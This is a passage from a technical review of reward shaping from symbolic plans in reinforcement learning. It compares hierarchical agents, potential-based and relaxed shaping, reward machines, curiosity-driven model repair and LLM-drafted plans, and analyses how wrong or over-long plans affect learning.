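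Müller and colleagues also write that exponential shaping guarantees convergence to the optimal policy. For Q-learning, this guarantee requires the state to include the highest plan step reached so far, and they do not mention including it. In Minecraft, that step can't be inferred from the inventory, because an agent holding one piece of wood may have collected wood once or several times. The ten successes with exponential shaping in Minecraft are solid evidence that the agents learned to complete the task within the budget, but showing that their policies were optimal would require measuring the routes they took.

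Every agent in this comparison stored its Q-values in a table, so the results don't show whether such tiny early potentials could guide a neural network. Müller and Kudenko later used an exponential potential with the same base in Cart Pole and Mountain Car, but neither test involved a plan.

### What a hierarchy loses and what shaping loses

In the over-planned task, ASGRL learned to complete the useless steps and then reach the goal. More training would not remove the detour, because the controller must visit the landmarks in order and gets a bonus for each. Müller and colleagues point out that a hierarchical agent is guaranteed to find the optimal policy only if its controller can also choose every basic action, such as a single step to the left. Adding those actions brings back much of the search that the hierarchy was meant to avoid.

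A landmark that the agent cannot reach does more damage than a useless one, because if the controller can't get past it, the agent fails however long it trains. Too few skills can have a similar effect. With five keys in a room and three skills for "has a key", all three might end with the wrong key. The agent can add skills until it finds no new end states, but each one takes training, and Guan and colleagues warn that this adds up to a lot of training when many irrelevant details distinguish states.

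Other hierarchical methods can have these problems too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that poorly designed skills can make learning slower than it would be without a hierarchy, and that a controller may assign subgoals the lower level cannot reach.

A shaped agent can ignore any plan step, because it always chooses among the basic actions and the plan affects only its rewards. However, a wrong plan can still waste training time. In the over-planned task, the linear agent never reached the goal, even though it had the stronger guarantee. ASGRL had no guarantee of finding the best route, but it reached the goal by a detour. For someone with a fixed training budget and no need for the shortest route, ASGRL would have been better than the linear agent. The exponential agent did better than both, but this ranking comes from one maze and one kind of surplus step.

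### Later work

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between ASGRL and exponential shaping. Several later projects address parts of the problem, often with a language model in place of the human expert. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes shaping rewards built from plans that a language model writes, with or without a program that checks them. Its test tasks include versions of Household, Mario and Minecraft. A checking program can catch some errors before training starts, which leaves fewer for the agent to tolerate.

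*Optimistic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Using Symbolic Model Estimates* (Sreedharan and Katz, 2023) removes the need for a supplied model. Its agent learns an optimistic symbolic model of the environment, and a planner uses that model to produce several different plans that direct exploration. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a hierarchical agent that revises its symbolic model and replans during learning.

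*SCOPE* (2025) trains a controller to propose subgoals to a lower level in a text-based crafting game. If the lower level fails to achieve a subgoal, the controller gets no reward for it and gradually learns to propose an easier one. These failures come mostly from imperfect skills rather than a faulty plan, often when the agent is carrying unfamiliar or surplus items. The same mechanism might still have helped ASGRL in Minecraft, where the controller had no alternative to the order it was given.

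*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* combines the two approaches. A language model writes a list of subgoals and scores how close each state is to the current subgoal, and the score supplies the potential. The agent chooses basic actions directly, with the current subgoal as an extra input, so it can learn to ignore a bad subgoal. It moves to the next subgoal only after completing the current one. If that rule has no exception, an impossible subgoal would stay current for the rest of the episode, and the agent would get no guidance towards later subgoals.

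## Approximate plans and missing actions in robotics and deep learning

The agents in the flag maze and the household tasks stored a separate Q-value for every state and action. A robot arm cannot do this, because its position varies continuously and it almost never returns to exactly the same state. It needs a neural network to estimate the values of new states from those of similar ones. Müller and Kudenko's Cart Pole and Mountain Car tests used such networks, but the shaping potentials in those tests did not come from plans. Most researchers who use plans to train robots have also changed the form of the reward, often giving up policy invariance for stronger guidance.

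The plans also take a different form, since a planner for a robot arm usually returns a trajectory, a list of positions for the hand and the object. The trajectory can fail because the planner ignores friction or assumes that the hand always goes where it is sent. These errors tend to leave the plan close to one that works, whereas a phantom flag makes most of a plan unreachable.

### A weaker guarantee that allows stronger guidance

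*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) introduced final-volume-preserving reward shaping. The optimal final volume of a task is the smallest set of states in which an optimal agent is certain to stay after some finite time. If a robot has to push a box to a target, this set contains only states with the box at the target. Shaping preserves the final volume if an agent that is optimal for the shaped reward also ends up inside this set, though it may take a different and slower route there.

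For a plan with L points, the agent receives 1 point for every move that ends at the goal. For every other move it receives

½ · (k + 1)/L · exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here k is the index of the nearest plan point, counting from zero, d is the distance to that point, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance from the plan. The agent receives more reward the further it gets along the plan and the closer it stays to the plan's points. Unlike a potential-based reward, this reward is not cancelled by later shaping terms.

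An example by Schubert and colleagues shows why that helps. An agent has to walk right to a flag and grab it, with γ = 0.7. In its first episode, it walks right and stays at the flag without grabbing it. In its second, it walks left. If the flag's position has a potential of 0.5, the agent gains 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 on arrival and loses 0.15 on every later step it stays there. The discounted losses add up to 0.35 and cancel the gain, so walking right looks no better than walking left. If the agent instead receives 0.5 for every move that ends at the flag, arriving there is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.7), or about 1.67, and the network learns to prefer walking right.

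The guarantee depends on the discount factor. Suppose no move outside the goal pays more than Δ, which is below 1, and the agent can reach the goal in t moves. Staying away from the goal then earns at most Δ/(1 − γ), while going straight there earns at least γᵗ⁻¹/(1 − γ). The shaping therefore preserves the final volume if

γ > Δ^(1/(t − 1))

Schubert and colleagues used γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.5 in their robot experiments, so this condition covers only goals up to seven moves away. Most pushes take longer, because the hand moves at most 0.1 units at a time on a table 3 units wide. A weaker condition applies to rewards that rise in steps by a constant factor. If the agent can always reach the next step within w moves, w replaces t in the condition, and if w is 1, any discount factor works.

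A good plan may come close to meeting the milder condition, but a wrong plan can lead to a place with no better-paid place nearby. Imagine that the plan runs into an obstacle missing from the planner's model, at a point where the agent earns 0.4 per move. The goal is 30 moves away by another route, with no payments on the way:

| Discount factor | Value of staying at the obstacle | Value of going to the goal |
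|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 75 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best policy for the shaped reward is to stay at the obstacle forever, so further training would not help. Leaving would be the better policy only if γ were above about 0.97. Potential-based shaping could also draw the agent to the obstacle, but a fully trained agent would leave.

The theorem also relies on the agent receiving a reward of 1 per move for as long as it stays at the goal. In the flag maze, the episode ends at the exit and the agent receives its reward once. If the example instead gave a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal, going there would be worth 0.75 at γ = 0.99, and staying at the obstacle would still be worth 40. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for tasks that end at the goal unless the designer makes the shaping rewards much smaller.

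### Robot arms with approximate plans

Schubert and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that pushes a box with a ball-shaped hand. The hand moved at random in 10% of time steps. They wrote the plan manually for a version without this noise, so the robot could not simply execute it. They used DDPG, a deep-learning method for continuous actions, to train 40 agents for each kind of reward. An agent counted as consistently successful only if its average final distance from the target over 30 tests was below 0.1.

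Some agents with the new shaping reached this standard after about 300 episodes, or 45,000 moves. No agent with potential-based shaping or without shaping reached it within 1,500 episodes. The results were similar in other pushing tasks and in two tasks where the arm had to pick up a disk and put it down elsewhere. One of 40 agents with potential-based shaping succeeded in an easier pushing task. When Schubert and colleagues replaced DDPG with PPO, the new shaping was only slightly better on a simple push but much better on a harder one, where the hand first had to go around the box.

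The potential-based agents may have been held back by an unnecessarily large potential. Schubert and colleagues multiplied the potential by 50 in the pushing tasks to bring the two kinds of reward to a similar scale, so it can reach 25. At γ = 0.9, staying at the goal forever is worth only 10 points without shaping. With shaping, an agent at the goal earns 1 point per move but loses about 2.5, so the correct value of being there is about −15. A new network whose estimates are near zero would rate almost any unexplored place above the goal. Linear shaping probably failed for the same reason in the over-planned Household task. The published comparison of potentials varies their shape but not the factor of 50, so it doesn't show how a smaller potential would have done. The experiments are good evidence that an approximate plan can guide a neural network, but weaker evidence that potential-based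 shaping can't do the same.

### Thinner plans and misleading plans

In *Learning to Execute*, published later in 2021, Schubert, Driess and colleagues trained a single network to work with many plans. The network receives the current plan and the robot's state as inputs, and the shaping reward encourages it to follow that plan. Potential-based shaping would not suit this purpose, because a fully trained agent would behave the same way whichever plan it received.

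The deliberately crude planner moved the box parallel to the table's edges in two separate pushes. A simple controller that executed its plans directly reached the goal less than 20% of the time. The trained agents succeeded more than half the time after a million moves and about 90% of the time after 30 million. They almost always pushed and turned the box in one continuous contact, although the plan called for letting go and pushing again from another side. So a network can learn to depart from a clumsy plan that still leads to the goal.

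Schubert and colleagues also degraded the plans by reducing the number of points from 50 to 12 and then to 3. The agents learned as well with 12 points as with 50. With 3, they learned slightly more slowly at first and then caught up. This tests incomplete plans, since every remaining point lay on a route to the goal. The nearest equivalent in the flag maze would be a plan that names only some of the rooms along the correct tour.

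Neither study tested a plan that leads to the wrong place, though both warn that such a plan could mislead the agent. *Learning to Execute* also says the shaping guarantees that a fully trained agent reaches its goal even with a wrong plan. That guarantee holds only if the discount factor is high enough for the distance involved, and it doesn't limit how long training would take.

Another experiment shows an advantage of giving the plan to the network. In a small two-dimensional world, three obstacles changed position after every episode, and a planner that knew the new positions supplied a new plan each time. The agent reached its goal about 90% of the time. A York agent would have had to relearn many of its Q-values after each new plan, but this agent had learned to follow plans in general. An agent that received only the goal never succeeded more than 60% of the time, though it also lacked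 the plan's information about where the obstacles were.

### Rewards for following a plan in order

Other researchers reward the agent for completing the steps of a symbolic plan in order. Ye, Arenz and Kersting (2025), in *Learning from Less*, use a planner called Dylan in this way. Each step of its plan specifies the facts that should hold afterwards, such as "has key". When the agent makes those facts true, it receives

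λ − (moves made so far / moves allowed)

or nothing if this is negative. The designer chooses λ. The agent earns nothing for skipping a step or completing one out of turn. Since it can earn each bonus only once per episode, it can't collect rewards by going in circles like the simulated bicycle.

In the test grid, the agent could reach the goal through an open blue door or by fetching a red key and unlocking a red door. Agents with Dylan's rewards learned faster than agents without them in a 12 × 12 grid, and in a 16 × 16 grid, PPO converged only with Dylan. These results are averages over three training runs. In a second version, the agent also received a penalty on each move, which was smaller when the planner rated its candidate plans as more likely to reach the goal. This version learned slightly faster in an 8 × 8 grid.

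Ye and colleagues did not test wrong rules, but the same grid shows what could happen. Suppose the rules leave out the blue door, so the plan is to get the key, open the red door and go to the goal. The goal is worth 1 point, γ = 0.99, λ = 0.5 and the limit is 100 moves. The agent picks up the key on move 6, opens the red door on move 12 and reaches the goal on move 20, earning bonuses of 0.44, 0.38 and 0.30. Going through the blue door would take only 10 moves but earn no bonus, because the agent would not have completed the first two steps of the plan.

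| Route | Discounted task reward | Task reward plus bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Blue door, 10 moves | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Red key and red door, 20 moves | 0.83 | 1.83 |

The bonuses have changed the optimal policy. An agent that learns perfectly will fetch the key every time, and more training will only make the agent do so more consistently. The blue door would remain the better choice only if all the bonuses together were worth less than 0.09 points. With a potential that starts at zero and returns to zero at the goal, the two routes would still total 0.91 and 0.83, however high the potential was along the red route.

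An incorrect plan is more dangerous here if the agent can carry it out. If the plan instead began with picking up a key that didn't exist, the agent would never earn any bonus. It would have to learn from the task's own reward, as if it had no plan, and could still find the blue door.

### One plan or all possible plans

Ordered rewards often take the form of a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which stage of the plan the agent has reached and gives rewards accordingly. The learning algorithm includes the machine's current stage in the state, which avoids the unstable estimates that can arise when a potential depends on earlier steps that the state doesn't record.

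*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a reward machine limits the agent. Its main example is a crafting game in which the agent needs a bridge. The agent can make an iron bridge from wood and iron in a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass in a toolshed. A sequential plan specifies one complete order, such as wood, grass, toolshed. A partial-order plan includes only the orderings that matter, so the agent may collect the grass before the wood. The maximally permissive machine accepts every partial-order plan for the goal, so the agent can also choose either bridge.

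They proved that the best policy under the permissive machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from any one partial-order plan. The latter is at least as good as the best policy for any sequential plan that partial-order plan covers. This is because a machine that accepts more plans rules out fewer policies. In the flag maze, accepting all plans would solve the problem of a plan that collects the flags in a poor order, since the better order is also a valid plan.

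In their experiments, agents trained on ten maps for each of three crafting tasks, with 10 million moves of Q-learning per agent. Agents lost a point for every move until they completed a plan that their machine accepted. Those with the permissive machine earned the most reward in all three tasks. On one map, the agent had to obtain either gold or a gem. The agent with the permissive machine got the gem in 60 moves, while an agent restricted to getting gold with a rope bridge needed 63. An agent restricted to getting gold with an iron bridge could not finish even after 10 million moves of training, although its plan was valid.

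The permissive machine learned more slowly than the others, especially in the task with the most plans. The York group's 2008 experiments showed the same trade-off. An abstract MDP with many rewarded routes distracted the agent, which did better with one route. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of actions in the model.

Accepting every plan does not help if the model lacks an action, because no plan can include that action. Varricchione and colleagues call a model adequate if some truly optimal policy passes through the stages of at least one of its plans in order. The permissive machine guarantees the true optimum only if the model is adequate. If the modeller forgets about collecting grass, the machine accepts only the iron bridge, even where a rope bridge would be much quicker. A potential based on the iron bridge would also draw the agent towards the factory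 at first, but the rope bridge would remain available as the best choice.

### Discovering a missing action

If a model has no action for unlocking a door, the York agents can't add the missing action, since they only add and remove facts about flags and connections. The robot in *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* can add whole actions to its model, and it uses the new model to create rewards for itself.

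The robot begins with a plan and a trained policy for each action in it. After carrying out an action, it compares the resulting facts with those the model predicts. If the facts don't match, the robot stops following the plan and starts to learn:

1. It restricts the failed action in its model. If it can't reach the table, for example, the model still allows it to reach the chair or the kitchen.
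2. It explores. A neural network predicts the outcome of each move, and the robot earns a curiosity reward that grows with the prediction error, so it seeks out situations it can't yet predict.
3. Whenever a move changes the symbolic facts, the program proposes a new action. The facts that changed become its effects, and the program works out its preconditions by comparing the situations in which the same change occurred.
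4. The planner combines the proposed actions into a new plan, and the program turns that plan into a reward machine.
5. The robot learns from the machine's reward when it completes a stage and from the curiosity reward otherwise. The program updates the model and makes new plans as it learns more.

In one example, the new plan is to turn on a light, pick up an object and put it down in the right place. The machine rewards the robot for these three events in that order.

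Many of the proposed actions are guesses, such as that a robot that has picked up an apple can pick up an orange in the same way. If the guess is wrong, the machine rewards a step that the robot can't complete. The program tests these guesses only indirectly. It raises the cost of every action in the current plan by 5% when the robot's average reward over recent episodes fails to improve, and lowers it when the reward improves. About 14 consecutive failures double the cost, and the rising cost eventually leads the planner to try other actions. This is slower and less precise than the York search, which looks for one particular flag, but it works without identifying which part of the plan is wrong.

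The test task was to place a can in a bin with a simulated robot arm. Researchers changed the environment in five ways, one at a time. In one case, a locked door blocked the way to the bin, and the robot had to unlock it by approaching a sensor before pushing it open. Training stopped when the robot succeeded 80% of the time or had made 500,000 moves. Each result is the average of ten runs.

Reinforcement learning without a symbolic model never succeeded. The new agent did at least as well as all the other hybrid agents in every scenario and adapted fastest in four of the five. Overall, it converged 20% faster than HyGOAL, an earlier agent from the same group. HyGOAL adapted faster in the locked-door scenario, probably because the new agent can't plan to unlock anything until it has done so once by chance. Versions without the curiosity reward or without the reward machine did worse than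 the full agent. When the light was off, a sensor gave almost no useful signal until the robot restored the light, and curiosity later led the robot to explore too much.

The robot can discover new actions but not new kinds of facts. It could learn to unlock the door only because its vocabulary already included the relevant facts and its detection software could recognise them. The success rates don't show whether the robot found the best way to adapt, since a robot that took an unnecessary detour to the bin would still count as successful. Policy invariance doesn't apply either, because neither the curiosity reward nor the machine's reward is a difference between potentials.

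### Plans and models written by language models

GPT-4o drafted Dylan's rules, and people then checked and corrected them. Ye and colleagues do not report how many rules were wrong. Zhu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback*, give an idea of how many errors such drafts can contain. They gave GPT-4-Turbo, a model now several generations old, the names of the actions and facts in seven planning domains and asked it for the actions' preconditions and effects. It found between 41% and 70% of the correct ones, depending on the domain. This measure doesn't count any incorrect conditions that the model added.

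Plans made from these drafts solved 5% of the tasks in one domain and none in the other six, because a single missing precondition can make a plan fail. When the program repeatedly tried out plans and used the error messages to correct the model, it recovered every precondition and effect and solved all the tasks. Zhu and colleagues executed the plans and did not turn them into rewards, so these results don't show how well a shaped agent would do, since a plan that fails at its fifth step can still guide a learner through the first four.

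Asking a language model to check the draft may not help much. In a preliminary experiment for *Text2World* (2025), a language model judged whether planning models contained semantic errors, such as an action that unlocks a door without requiring a key. It was right 55% of the time, close to chance. Zhu and colleagues' program got much better information from the environment's error messages.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* measured errors in plans intended for shaping. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, a small open model released in 2024, wrote plans for 20 grid tasks. On average, a plan had 8 steps, compared with about 3.6 in the correct version. It covered 54.8% of the correct subgoals and included 5.3 extra ones. However, these figures come from an automatic comparison of words, and many of the extra steps were small movements such as turning left to face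 a wall, so some were probably unnecessary rather than wrong. Müller and colleagues' over-planned task shows that even unnecessary steps can ruin learning if the potential rises linearly.

The same study then trained agents in a 6 × 6 grid with a key and a door. Agents that received the current subgoal as an input succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 28.1% for plain PPO. The researchers had switched off the shaping reward to save computing time, so this comparison does not test shaping. Each kind of agent had only three runs of 30,000 moves, and PPO usually needs about 500,000 to learn the task. The more useful finding was that no agent ever advanced to its second subgoal. The program recognised phrases such as "pick up" followed by an object, but the language model had written "Move down to reach the wall". Because the program could not link the plan to the environment, the agent would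 have been stuck even if every step had been sensible.

Had the agents advanced, the shaping formula as printed would have caused another problem. It scores the states before and after a move against the same subgoal:

γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Suppose the agent completes subgoal g₁ in state s, with a score of 1. The shaping reward for the next move subtracts the score of s for the new subgoal, g₂. If that score is 0, the agent keeps the point it earned for g₁, as it would keep one of Dylan's bonuses. A plan with an unnecessary but achievable subgoal could therefore change the optimal policy, contrary to the study's proof, which depends on all the terms cancelling. This follows from the formula, but no experiment has tested it. To restore the cancellation, the program would have to score s′ against the subgoal that applies after the move. It should also add the number of completed subgoals to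 the potential, because otherwise the agent would lose a point each time it completed one.
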